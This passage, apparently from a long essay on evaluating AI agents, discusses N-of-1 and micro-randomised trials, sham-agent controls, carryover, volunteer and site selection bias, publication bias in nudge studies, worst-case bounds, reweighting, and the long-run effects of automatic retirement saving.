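Schmid and Yang write that this kind of pooling supports conclusions about the population the participants come from. In SAMSON, that population is limited to people who had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting, and who were willing to spend a year finding out why. Their mean age was 65.5, and 90 per cent were white, so the 0.90 is not an estimate for everyone who takes a statin. In STOMP, a trial of people new to statins, nobody stopped taking the statin or the placebo because of side effects.

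Measuring each person more carefully does not make a sample more representative, and it can make a mistaken conclusion about the population more convincing. Blackston, Chapple and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, simulated a treatment that had no effect in the population of interest but helped a subgroup. When half of a sample of 30 came by mistake from the subgroup, ordinary randomised trials wrongly found an effect in the population 6 to 10 per cent of the time. Pooled N-of-1 trials did so 37 to 40 per cent of the time in three of the four settings, and 13 per cent in the noisiest. They detected a real benefit in the people measured, but too many of those people came from the subgroup. Pooling N-of-1 trials therefore leaves the selection term unchanged. The evidence on workplace programmes addresses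 who volunteers.

Interference may occur even with a tablet that somebody swallows in private. Howard and colleagues suggest that the nocebo effect may be so strong for statins partly because so many people take them. More users means more reports of symptoms, more media interest, and more people on the drug who read the stories and start to notice their own aches. SAMSON did not test this conjecture. If it is right, Y_i(1, p) depends on p through what people have heard, and the first few patients to take statins would have felt better on them than patients do today. The same process could make people's experience of AI agents better or worse, depending on the stories. No N-of-1 trial would detect this effect, because the trial changes only one person's treatment.

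### Does running the trial help the person?

Howard, Wood and Francis credit the personal results with getting half the SAMSON participants back on statins, and propose that doctors might prescribe such experiments. But SAMSON had no comparison group of similar patients who went without a trial, so some of the 30 who restarted might have done so anyway. StatinWISE gives another reason for caution. Of the 113 people who completed that trial and received their results, 74 had restarted statins or intended to. They included 68 per cent of the 96 whose results suggested that statins were probably not to blame for their symptoms, and 53 per cent of the 17 who learned that statins might be contributing. The gap is uncertain because the second group was so small, but it would probably be larger if the personal results had been driving the decision.

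The PREEMPT trial tested whether N-of-1 trials help patients by randomising people to have one or not. *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, by Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, describes 215 patients in northern California with chronic muscle or joint pain. Of these, 107 were assigned to usual care, and the other 108 each chose two treatments with their clinician and alternated between them. An app reminded them which treatment to take and asked about their pain every day. After six months both groups had improved. The N-of-1 group was ahead by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78 that measures how much pain interferes with life. The interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 worse. Richard Kravitz, who led the trial, told Healio (2018) that "the primary outcome failed, contrary to our expectations".

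The interval includes a modest benefit, so PREEMPT does not prove that personal experiments are useless for pain. Patients in the N-of-1 group reported more shared decision-making about their medication, and 88 per cent of them agreed that the app could help people like them. A reviewer who had interviewed only those patients would have reported favourably on a method that had not measurably reduced their pain.

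A sound experiment may fail to help because the two treatments a patient chose were about equally good, so that knowing the better one is worth little, or because people do not follow their results. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, a later analysis of 87 patients who finished their trials, found that the changes were "not always in the expected direction". PREEMPT is not an exception. Samuel, Wootton and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*, found 12 trials that compared the method with usual care, eight of them with published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome, and it had not truly randomised its patients. Most were too small to detect a moderate benefit. For now, the case for N-of-1 trials rests on what they reveal about a treatment, and whether taking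 part makes people better off remains open.

### Randomising five times a day

Month-long periods suit a tablet but are long for testing a phone notification. HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, was tested in a six-week "micro-randomised trial" of 44 adults. At up to five user-chosen moments a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, and the trial compared the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes with and without one. One person could supply up to 210 randomised moments in six weeks, whereas SAMSON took a year to get 12 periods.

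Over the six-week trial, a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253, an increase of 14 per cent that fell just short of statistical significance. At the start it had added 167 steps, or 66 per cent. Suggestions to go for a walk raised step counts by 24 per cent overall and 107 per cent at the start, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. A trial that stopped after the first few days would have found a benefit nearly five times the six-week average. This is an example of the fading novelty that 3ie warns about, measured in software that resembles the health functions of a life-managing AI.

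The method suits any small decision that an agent makes repeatedly, such as whether to propose an earlier bedtime or query a purchase, but it can miss wider effects. A thirty-minute step count cannot show whether somebody who walked at three o'clock then skipped the walk they would have taken at six. The method also compares moments with and without a suggestion for a person who has the app, rather than life with and without the app. If people begin to ignore their phones because suggestions come too often, that affects all later moments, with or without a suggestion, so the comparison can miss the harm. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a successor trial that begins with a week in which participants wear an activity tracker but do not yet have the app, and that runs for a year, which is long enough to see where the fading ends.

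### A trial with a sham agent

A trial of life-managing AI could follow the design of the statin trials, with three conditions in place of the three kinds of bottle. The user has the real agent in some fortnights, a sham agent in others, and no agent in the rest. The sham agent has the same name, voice and morning message as the real one, but it gives generic plans, such as a grocery list for an average household, a reminder to go to bed at eleven, or a suggestion to review subscriptions.

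Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, propose N-of-1 trials of AI systems and sketch a suitable way of ordering three conditions. Each block contains every condition once, in random order, so two blocks might run ABC, BCA. With two-week periods, four blocks would take 24 weeks. Each evening the user rates the day from 0 to 100, and the trial also records measures that do not depend on mood, such as money spent, hours slept and appointments missed. A weekly question to someone else in the household would capture some of the effects on non-users. If the user switches the agent off on the fifth day because they cannot bear it, the ratings continue, but the analysis should not count the relief of the following days in the agent's favour. SAMSON had a similar rule for months in which people stopped their tablets early.

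Suppose the average day scores 50 with no agent, 56 with the sham and 58 with the real agent. The total benefit is 8 points, of which 6 come from having any plan and any attention, and 2 from the real agent's use of information about the user. The equivalent of the nocebo ratio is 6 / 8 = 0.75. A user with no sham fortnights would credit the agent's intelligence with all 8 points. Kashmir Hill's week of AI advice was open to this error. The sham is an active control, which researchers have also used to test AI advice. Reporting the two differences would be safer than reporting the ratio, because the ratio's denominator would be close to zero for a user who gained almost nothing from the agent, the same problem as with the SAMSON participants.

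A 24-week trial allows four fortnights in each condition. If a user's fortnightly averages vary by about 5 points for reasons unrelated to the agent, the standard error of a difference between conditions is 5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 3.5 points, and the margin of error is about 7. The trial could just detect the 8-point benefit of having an agent, but it would be far too imprecise to measure the 2-point difference between the agent and the sham. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take 48 fortnights in each condition, or five and a half years in total, and the developer would have replaced the agent several times by then. Twelve users following the same protocol could supply those fortnights in 24 weeks, though more users would be needed if the effect varied among them. The result would be an average for the twelve, with only a rough estimate for each user.

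Pooling N-of-1 trials reduces the number of participants needed. In *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies*, Carrozzo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with a real app in mind, a planning calendar called aktivplan for people recovering from heart disease. Pooled N-of-1 trials needed about 30 people in each group to detect an effect reliably, while an ordinary randomised trial needed 300 or more.

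### Where the design strains

Schmid and Yang's criteria for when an N-of-1 trial is appropriate include a stable condition, a treatment that starts and stops acting quickly, and outcomes that return to their starting level after each period. Statins met these criteria well enough once SAMSON was limited to symptoms that appeared within two weeks. A life-managing agent violates nearly all of them to some degree.

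Blinding is harder to maintain with a life-managing agent than with a statin. The SAMSON participants knew that some of their tablets would be placebos, but this did not spoil the trial because they could not tell which. A user will probably recognise a generic plan within days, for example when it suggests salmon to a vegetarian. After that, results from the sham fortnights reflect the user's disappointment as well as the effect of receiving attention, which exaggerates the real agent's advantage. PREEMPT had the same difficulty because participants can tell massage from a pill. The experimenter can at least ask users at the end of each fortnight which agent they think they had, and check whether the benefit persists among those who guessed wrong.

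A sham that only gives generic plans differs from the real agent in two ways, because it neither tailors the plans to the user nor makes the phone calls. Another sham could do the same work as the agent but with poorer judgement, for example by booking any free appointment rather than the one that suits the user. Comparing the agent with the first sham would measure the value of everything it adds to a generic plan, while comparing it with the second would measure only the value of its choices. Either comparison is defensible, but the experimenter has to decide beforehand which effect to measure.

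Another problem is carryover, when the effect of one period lasts into the next. In drug trials, researchers either leave a gap without treatment, called a washout, so that the first drug can leave the body, or ignore the early part of each period. StatinWISE used only data from the last seven days of each two-month period. In simulations by Blackston and colleagues, strong carryover raised the false-positive rate in pooled N-of-1 trials from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent, and adding a term for carryover to the statistical model hardly changed this. Researchers can use a drug's half-life to work out how long to wait, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a habit.

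Carrozzo and colleagues argue that carryover from an app's notifications may be negligible over a short period. That is reasonable for a single reminder, but aktivplan is meant to help patients form lasting exercise habits. If it works, they will keep exercising during the comparison periods without it, and the trial will understate its benefit. An agent that teaches its user to plan meals would create the same bias. The opposite bias is also possible. If people get worse at managing their own calendars while the agent does it for them, they will do badly in the fortnights without it, and the agent will appear to do more good than it does. The average difference between conditions cannot distinguish these cases. Measuring for a week or two before the user first gets the agent would help, since one could then check whether the later fortnights without it are better or worse than that initial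 period.

In a drug trial only the patient can change, but an agent with a memory changes too, because it has more information in its fourth fortnight than in its first. The experimenter could erase the memory before each period, but that would test an agent that always starts afresh, which is not the product people use. Keeping the memory makes the agent's fortnights differ, so their average doesn't exactly describe any of them. Konigorski and colleagues suggest comparing versions with and without memory in the same user, which would measure the effect of memory. Even complete erasure would leave the agent's work in place, so a bill it had moved to a cheaper supplier would stay lower in the fortnights without the agent.

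Alternating between conditions cannot test irreversible decisions. A user who moves house on the agent's advice in week five lives in the new house for the rest of the trial, whichever condition comes next. Resigning from a job or ending a relationship creates the same problem. Randomising the order does not help, because the decision happens only once and there is no second user with the same life. Konigorski and colleagues rule out self-experiments for high-stakes medical treatments, such as surgery and chemotherapy, and require evidence from ordinary randomised trials. A careful experimenter would likewise bar the agent from making irreversible decisions during the trial. The results would then cover groceries, bedtimes and reminders, and a user who later let the agent choose a flat would be relying on 24 weeks in which it had made no such choice.

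## Selection of people, sites and published results: wellness, energy reports and nudges

Taking part in a trial like this is so demanding that most people would refuse, and those who agreed would hardly be typical. The selection term, which is the average effect across everyone minus the average effect among volunteers, is therefore unlikely to be zero, but a trial that observes only volunteers cannot measure it. Better evidence comes from health, energy and government, where some researchers also had data on the people, places or results that trials usually miss.

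### Employees who joined a wellness programme

Workplace wellness programmes combine health checks with classes and small rewards, and they cover more than 50 million American workers. Most early evaluations compared employees who joined with those who did not. Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, randomised the offer instead. In 2016 they invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to fill in a 15-minute survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did so. They then offered a programme to 3,300 of the respondents, chosen at random, and excluded the other 1,534. The programme included a health screening, an online health-risk questionnaire, and courses such as weight management and tai chi, with paid time off to attend. In the first year, 56 per cent of those offered the programme completed the screening and the questionnaire.

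The joiners already differed from the non-joiners before the study began. Over the previous 13 months, they had spent $115 a month less on medical care than people who did not join, and the average was $479 a month. They also went to the gym more often and were far more likely to have entered the town's annual running event. But they were not simply the healthiest employees. The programme attracted fewer people with very high medical bills but also fewer with none, and the joiners had taken slightly more sick leave than the others.

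Because the offer was random, Jones and colleagues could estimate the programme's effect by comparing everyone who had an offer with everyone who did not. People with an offer spent $10.80 a month more on medical care. Only about 60 per cent of those with insurance records had joined, and an offer presumably has no effect on people who ignore it, so the effect per joiner is $10.80 / 0.6, or about $18 a month. The researchers then compared joiners with non-joiners in the same workforce, as older studies had done.

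| First-year outcome | Joiners minus non-joiners | The same, adjusted | Effect from the random offer | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Gym visits per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Entered the running event (percentage points) | +5.9 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |

The random offer had no effects distinguishable from zero. An evaluator who could only compare joiners with non-joiners would have concluded that the programme saved $137 a month per person. Adjusting for past spending, demographics and survey answers would have reduced that figure only to $104, which is still outside the 99 per cent interval around the randomised estimate. Savings did not appear later either, in data that ran to 30 months. This was one programme on one campus, and others may work better, but its results rule out 84 per cent of 112 earlier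 estimates of how such programmes affect medical spending and absence.

The maker of an AI agent could easily repeat the mistake. If subscribers pay fewer late fees than other people, that may only mean that organised people are more likely to subscribe. Randomising the offer removes this error but leaves the selection term unchanged. The $18 is an estimate for people who joined because they had an offer. It does not measure the effect on the 44 per cent who did not take up the offer, or on the 7,625 employees who never completed the survey and whose medical bills were higher on average. Jones and colleagues accept that some of those who stayed away might have benefited. Similarly, a perfectly randomised trial among people who sign up for an AI agent would not measure its effect on people who don't.

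### Half a million healthy volunteers

UK Biobank, a medical research database, has a much larger sample and a much lower rate of volunteering. Between 2006 and 2010 its organisers wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 503,317 of them, or 5.45 per cent, came to an assessment centre. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) compared them with the rest of the population. People in the least deprived areas were more than twice as likely to take part as those in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15 per cent of participants smoked, against 22 per cent nationally. At ages 70 to 74 the participants' death rate was 46.2 per cent below the national rate for men and 55.5 per cent below it for women. The sample therefore underestimated mortality in that age group by about half, and recruiting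 another half a million people with the same kind of letter would presumably not have corrected the error.

Fry and colleagues do not think this undermines the database's main purpose of studying how exposures relate to disease. A volunteer sample may contain too few smokers, but comparing smokers with non-smokers will still give the right result if smoking harms the volunteers as much as it harms everyone else. Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, using 18 household surveys in England and Scotland with a mean response rate of 68 per cent. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who never had, compared with 1.99 times in the surveys. Most other risk factors also agreed closely, although smoking had a weaker link to lung cancer in UK Biobank. The surveys are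 a better benchmark than UK Biobank but still an imperfect one, because they missed about a third of the people they approached.

*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared UK Biobank with the census, which about 95 per cent of people complete. It checked 21 simple associations between traits such as age, health, education and employment. The associations in UK Biobank differed substantially from those in the census, and a few had the wrong sign. Participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, whereas in the census older people were more likely to. Presumably many older people in poor health did not feel up to visiting an assessment centre, so the older participants were healthier than their age group as a whole.

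These findings are compatible because Batty and colleagues mostly studied well-established risk factors and deaths that came years after people had joined, while Van Alten and colleagues studied traits that directly affect who takes part. The effect of an AI agent is probably closer to the second case. Tobacco damages a volunteer's arteries in much the same way as anyone else's, but the benefit of an agent depends on how many appointments and bills a person has, how much access they grant and how clearly they give instructions, all of which could also influence whether they volunteer.

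### The first ten sites of an energy programme

Selection can also occur among sites, even when almost no one chooses whether to take part. Opower, a company that works for electricity suppliers, mails households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to save. Households get the letters unless they call to cancel, and in the average programme about 0.6 per cent do so in the first year. By February 2013, 58 suppliers had begun 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tests whether the first ten trials could have predicted the results of the next 101.

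Few programmes have better evidence behind them than those ten trials provided. The trials included 508,000 households in various parts of the country and tested nearly the same letter, which cut electricity use by an average of 1.7 per cent. In the next 101 trials, the average cut was 1.26 per cent.

Allcott tried to close the gap with data on individual households, such as income, home size and energy use relative to neighbours. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave a prediction that was 0.41 percentage points too high, hardly better than making no adjustment. A linear model's prediction was 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the first ten sites and were three times as common in the later ones, so the model predicted that savings would rise, but they fell. Nationally, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings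 by $560 million to $920 million. Predicted and actual savings at the later sites had no positive correlation, so the predictions did not help rank those sites either.

In an even earlier test, researchers hung energy comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten programmes.

The early sites were favourable because of which suppliers joined first and which customers they enrolled. Opower's founders began with personal contacts and cold calls, and talked to between 50 and 100 suppliers to get their first ten. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Investor-owned suppliers, which often have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, mostly waited until others had shown that the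 programme worked or until regulators required them to save energy. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they trusted the company's advice less. Within a supplier's area, managers often started with heavy users, who had more to cut, and each later group did about 0.09 points worse than the one before.

Only the focus on heavy users was deliberately meant to start where the letters would work best. According to Allcott, Opower and the suppliers knew little at first about how the effects would vary between suppliers. The bias is therefore hard to detect from the motives of the people involved, and it is also hard to remove afterwards. Measured differences between suppliers, such as ownership, size and local politics, explain just under a third of the decline from earlier sites to later ones. Allcott also used such differences to predict the average effect across all 111 sites. The predictions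 were unreliable when based on fewer than about 25 sites, whereas a much smaller random sample of sites gave a reasonable estimate.

For an AI agent, a site might be a country, an employer or a town. An agent that telephones businesses will do best where businesses answer the phone and tolerate automated callers, so a company has good reason to launch there first. Good results from the first six markets for Gemini Tasks would be accurate for those six, but a reader who used them to predict results in the 184 that followed would be making the assumption that failed for Opower, with fewer trials to support it.

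### Results that reach a journal

Even if every participant and site were typical, readers would still see only the published results. The evidence on nudges shows how much this can matter. A nudge is an attempt to change what people do by altering the wording or layout of a choice, as when a city rewrites its letter about unpaid bills. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that early successes led hundreds of organisations to adopt the approach, but that further trials then produced inconsistent findings and smaller effects than expected.

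Some governments set up nudge units, teams that design and test such changes for public agencies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, with trials published in academic journals. In the journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a one-third increase over the control groups. At the nudge units, the average was 1.4 points, an 8 per cent increase.

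DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power (many trials were too small to detect a realistic effect reliably). Differences between the nudges, such as their topic and how they worked, account for most of the rest.

Power matters because a small trial can only produce a statistically significant result by overestimating the effect. In the 24-week trial of a real agent against a sham one, the real agent's advantage was 2 points and the standard error was about 3.5, so an estimate had to reach about 7 to be significant. If 100 people each ran this trial, about eight would get a significant result by luck, and their estimates would average about 8.5 points. If only those eight published, readers would think the agent's judgement helped more than four times as much as it did, even though nobody had made a mistake or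 altered any data. With a standard error of 0.5, nearly all the trials would be significant and their average would be close to 2.

The nudge units' average avoids this problem because it includes the trials that found no effect. Jones and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in research on wellness programmes, where non-significant results appeared to be only a third as likely to be published as significant savings. This may help explain why their findings differed even from those of earlier randomised trials.

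The nudge units mostly ran different experiments from those in the journals, so the fall from 8.7 to 1.4 points does not measure how much less effective nudges become when governments scale them up. If DellaVigna and Linos are right, most of the gap comes from journals publishing results selectively, and a city that expected 8.7 points and got 1.4 would be wrong to blame its staff for a poor roll-out. An average gain of 1.4 points is still worth having, because it means 14,000 more people take up a service for every million who get the letter, usually at little cost.

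Small trials of AI agents are open to the same distortion, even when carefully randomised. A public list of trials registered before they start would let readers see how many produced nothing to report.

### What a pilot proves without assumptions

Suppose that 5 per cent of people volunteer to try an AI agent and that 80 per cent of the volunteers benefit. (This is already generous, since most trials measure an average and cannot show which individuals gained.) How many people would benefit if everyone had the agent? Leave interference aside, let v be the share who volunteer, b the share of volunteers who benefit and q the unknown share of everyone else who would. Then

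share of everyone who would benefit = v × b + (1 − v) × q.

The volunteers contribute 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The other 95 per cent of people contribute between 0, if the agent would help none of them, and 0.95, if it would help them all. The share of the whole population that the agent would help therefore lies between 4 and 99 per cent. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, because they allow for every possibility the data do not exclude.

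The width of the range is 1 − v, or 95 percentage points, and depends only on the share of people who did not take part. Following the volunteers for longer or measuring them more precisely would not narrow it. Even with five million volunteers from a country of 100 million, the range would still run from 4 to 99 per cent. Enrolling people by default, unless they opt out, would narrow it. If 90 per cent took part and 80 per cent of them benefited, the range would be 72 to 82 per cent. Default enrolment is also why the trials of Opower's letters left so little doubt about the households in them.

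Bounds on an average effect can be worse, because they are finite only if the outcome has a highest and lowest possible value. A rating of one's day from 0 to 100 has these limits, but the money an agent with access to a bank account might save or lose has no obvious ones.

Interference would remove even the 4 per cent, since some of those volunteers might lose the benefit once everyone had the agent.

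An agent that helps 80 per cent of volunteers would almost certainly help some other people too. But the bounds show how much of any narrower answer comes from belief rather than data. To conclude that most people would benefit, for instance, one has to believe that the agent would help at least about 48 per cent of those who did not volunteer, because 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.48 is about half. That may well be true, but the pilot contains no evidence for it.

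### Reweighting the volunteers

The usual way to get a narrower answer is to reweight the volunteers so that they resemble the population. Say the pilot took place in a town of 10,000 adults, 40 per cent of them aged 60 or over. Of the 500 volunteers, 450 were under 60 and only 50 were older. The agent benefited 84 per cent of the younger volunteers and 44 per cent of the older ones, which gives 80 per cent overall. Reweighting counts each older volunteer four times, because older people are 40 per cent of the town but 10 per cent of the volunteers, and counts each younger one as two thirds of a person. The estimate for the town is

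0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 44 = 68 per cent.

The same principle applies with more traits. The analyst estimates each person's probability of volunteering from everything known about them and weights each volunteer by one divided by that probability.

The estimate narrowed from a 95-point range to a single number entirely because of the assumption that people who did not volunteer would benefit as often as volunteers of the same age. Allcott calls the general version external unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same measured traits, whether someone is in the sample is unrelated to how much the treatment would help them. An analyst can relax the assumption instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. If the rate among non-volunteers might differ from that of volunteers of the same age by up to 15 points in either direction, the estimate becomes a range from 54 to 82 per cent.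 That is much more useful than 4 to 99, and it makes explicit how far the analyst is prepared to generalise from the volunteers.

Reweighting also needs overlap, which means every kind of person in the population must have had some chance of being in the sample. Muse's first users were all adults in the United States. Reweighting cannot make them represent 15-year-olds or people with French bank accounts, because the data include no such people to count more heavily.

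Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Older people account for 40 per cent of the weighted estimate but only 50 of the 500 volunteers, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 250 people drawn at random. In UK Biobank, van Alten and colleagues found that volunteering reduced the effective sample size to 32 per cent of the actual size.

Van Alten and colleagues' results show how well reweighting can work. Using census data on age, education, employment, housing, health and other traits, they removed 87 per cent of the bias in one set of associations on average. This test was somewhat easy, since the weights used the same variables whose associations they were meant to correct. When the researchers left those variables out of the model, the weights still removed about 69 per cent, evidently because the remaining traits carried a good deal of information about the missing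 ones. In Opower's case, however, reweighting on household data achieved almost nothing.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone has measured the traits that matter. A census does not measure enthusiasm for AI. People who offer to hand tasks to an agent, such as the employees who chose to enter the trading experiment Project Deal, probably like AI more than neighbours of the same age, education and income. They may also gain more from an agent, because they connect more accounts to it, learn how to instruct it and persist after its first mistake. Suppose enthusiasts make up a fifth of every age group in the town and supplied all 500 volunteers. The 68 per cent is then correct for enthusiasts. If the agent would help only 30 per cent of everyone else, the true figure for the town is 0.2 × 68 + 0.8 × 30, or about 38 per cent, which is outside even the relaxed range. Weighting by age cannot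 reveal this, because the volunteers are equally unusual at every age.

Enthusiasm for AI does not always make a trial's results too favourable. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers (METR, 2026). The 57 participants listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Many other programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

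The raw results suggested that AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent for programmers who had been in an earlier METR trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes AI probably saved more time than this, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the trial. It also lists other causes of the selection, including a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and warns that programmers' own estimates of their speed can be unreliable. The evidence that enthusiasm for AI kept people out of the trial is stronger than the evidence that those people would have gained more from using it.

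Enthusiasts join trials that give people an agent and avoid trials that might take one away. An analyst who knows only the participants' age, income and experience could not tell from the data which kind of selection had occurred, or how strong it was. Assuming that non-volunteers would benefit no more than volunteers would cut the pilot's upper bound from 99 to 80 per cent. That assumption is plausible for a new consumer agent, but the reverse is true for METR's programmers.

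Researchers could try to measure enthusiasm directly. Van Alten and colleagues advise new biobanks to ask volunteers questions that also appear in a census or another representative source, so that analysts can later calculate weights. A trial of an AI agent could likewise ask its volunteers how they feel about AI, and put the same questions to a random sample of the public. Weighting would work only if some unenthusiastic people had volunteered. If none had, the researchers would have to recruit some, perhaps by paying them much more than an enthusiast would accept. Some of these recruits would take the money and leave the agent switched off. The trial should still include them in its results, because plenty of people would do the same if the agent arrived free on their phones.

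## Automatic saving and robo-advisers: from early users to whole workforces

Some tools that manage people's money were first used by volunteers and have since been extended to people who never asked for them. The best record of this comes from retirement saving in the United States. Many employers there offer a 401(k), a tax-favoured account funded by a share of each employee's pay, which the employer often matches. Administrative records show what each employee chose and when they changed it.

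### Save More Tomorrow

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow for employees who want to save more but keep putting it off. Employees agree in advance to save a larger share of their pay starting with their next raise. The share goes up again with each later raise until it reaches a ceiling or the employee leaves the scheme. Inertia, which had kept these employees from saving more, then helps keep them in the scheme.

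*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2001; journal version 2004) describes the first trial, which began in 1998 at a midsize manufacturing company. Of the 315 eligible employees, 286 agreed to meet an investment consultant hired by the company. The consultant first recommended an immediate increase in saving, which 79 accepted. The other 207 were offered the Save More Tomorrow plan, which would increase their saving rate by 3 percentage points at each pay raise, and 162 joined. After three raises, in 28 months, their average saving rate had gone from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of pay.

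The increases in saving were large but barely changed take-home pay. An hourly employee on $30,000 who saved 3.5 per cent had $28,950 left before tax. After the average raise of 3.25 per cent and the first increase in saving, the same employee had $28,962. Only 33 people left the scheme before the third raise, and they kept saving at the higher rate they had reached.

The joiners were 78 per cent of those who received the offer, but only about half of the eligible employees. They also had the most room to improve, since the 29 people who avoided the consultant were already saving 6.6 per cent. Thaler and Benartzi did not randomise the offer, so nobody knows how much the joiners would have saved without it. The saving rates also cover only employees who stayed with the company for the whole period, a restriction that later mattered a great deal.

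The 78 per cent take-up rate did not carry over to other employers. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, cite a later study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler in which about 25 per cent of employees took up automatic increases when they had to opt in. At the manufacturer, employees had received the offer in a personal meeting, from someone who had just proposed a harder option.

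When employers made the increases the default and let employees opt out, take-up in the same study was about 85 per cent. But in all but one of its plans the data ended before the first increase was due, so this figure mostly counted employees who had not yet opted out. Choi and colleagues found that, across 21 plans, contributions actually rose for 43 per cent of employees on the first scheduled date, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third. Some of the others were already saving at or above the plan's ceiling and so had no increase to accept, but excluding them hardly changed the result at two firms where Choi and colleagues checked.

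Acceptance varies a good deal by setting. In plans run by the fund manager Vanguard, it was about 60 per cent on each of the first three dates. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose from 2 to 5 to 8 per cent of income with no significant increase in opt-outs, though by then opting out also meant giving up a larger employer contribution.

### Automatic enrolment and its early warning

Automatic enrolment makes joining the plan the default. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that introduced it for new employees. According to Thaler and Benartzi, participation among newly eligible workers rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Most of the new participants stayed at the default contribution of 3 per cent of pay, though many would have chosen a higher rate on their own.

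The second finding can cancel much of the first. Imagine that the 49 per cent who would have joined anyway would have saved 6 per cent of pay, and that under automatic enrolment half of them settle for the default of 3 per cent. The other 37 per cent who now participate also save 3 per cent. The average saving rate across all employees was

0.49 × 6 = 2.94 per cent of pay,

and is now

0.245 × 6 + 0.615 × 3 = 3.32 per cent.

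Participation has risen by 37 points, but saving has risen by less than 0.4 points. If three quarters of the people who would have joined anyway had accepted the default, saving would have risen by less than 0.01 points.

Madrian and Shea saw this danger. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes their remark that, in simulations for an earlier draft, default behaviour could lower total 401(k) savings after only a few years. Madrian and Shea suggest that people stay at the default partly from inertia and partly because they see it as investment advice. An employer that sets a 3 per cent default out of caution may therefore be giving advice unintentionally.

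The policy spread anyway. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* reports that a 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically and raise their contributions by default.

### What happened to the gain

Choi and colleagues estimated how much such policies add to savings once people have had time to change their minds, change jobs and spend the money. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both between 2005 and 2011. The policies applied only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. They converted each person's accumulated savings, net of withdrawals, into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same sum.

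The table gives the average gain in percentage points of pay. The first column of figures shows what a reader of the early studies might have projected from employees' first year, assuming that 85 per cent accept automatic increases.

| Policy | First year projected forward | Five years of behaviour, less employer contributions lost by leaving | Also less withdrawals | Also adjusted for differences between cohorts |
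|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment (4 firms) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Automatic increases added later (2 firms) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both at once (3 firms) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the adjustment applied throughout, the average gain across the nine firms falls from 2.6 points to 0.6.

One reason is that employees who had joined under the old rules caught up. At the firm with the highest default among those that introduced only automatic enrolment, new employees' total contributions were 2.3 points ahead of theirs when the deadline for opting out passed, but only 0.6 ahead by the end of the first year. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows a similar rise in participation without automatic enrolment, from about 55 per cent in the second month of employment to 80 per cent by the twentieth. In the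 notation for one-person trials, Y_i(0, p) was rising, so an early comparison correctly measured a gap that later narrowed.

Job changes reduced savings further. Between 43 and 90 per cent of employees, depending on the firm, left within five years. Many lost some or all of their employer's contributions, which in several plans belonged to the employee only after three years or more. Anyone who moves between two firms with automatic increases also starts again at the initial contribution rate.

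People who left a firm withdrew 42 per cent of their balances in cash. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without asking and post a cheque, and nearly all the money in such accounts left the retirement system. Someone earning $30,000 who joins at a default of 3 per cent and leaves after a year has put in $900. Automatic enrolment produces many accounts of this size. Employees who joined under the new policies therefore cashed out a larger share of their balances, by about 9 percentage points, though the two cohorts behaved much alike at any given balance.

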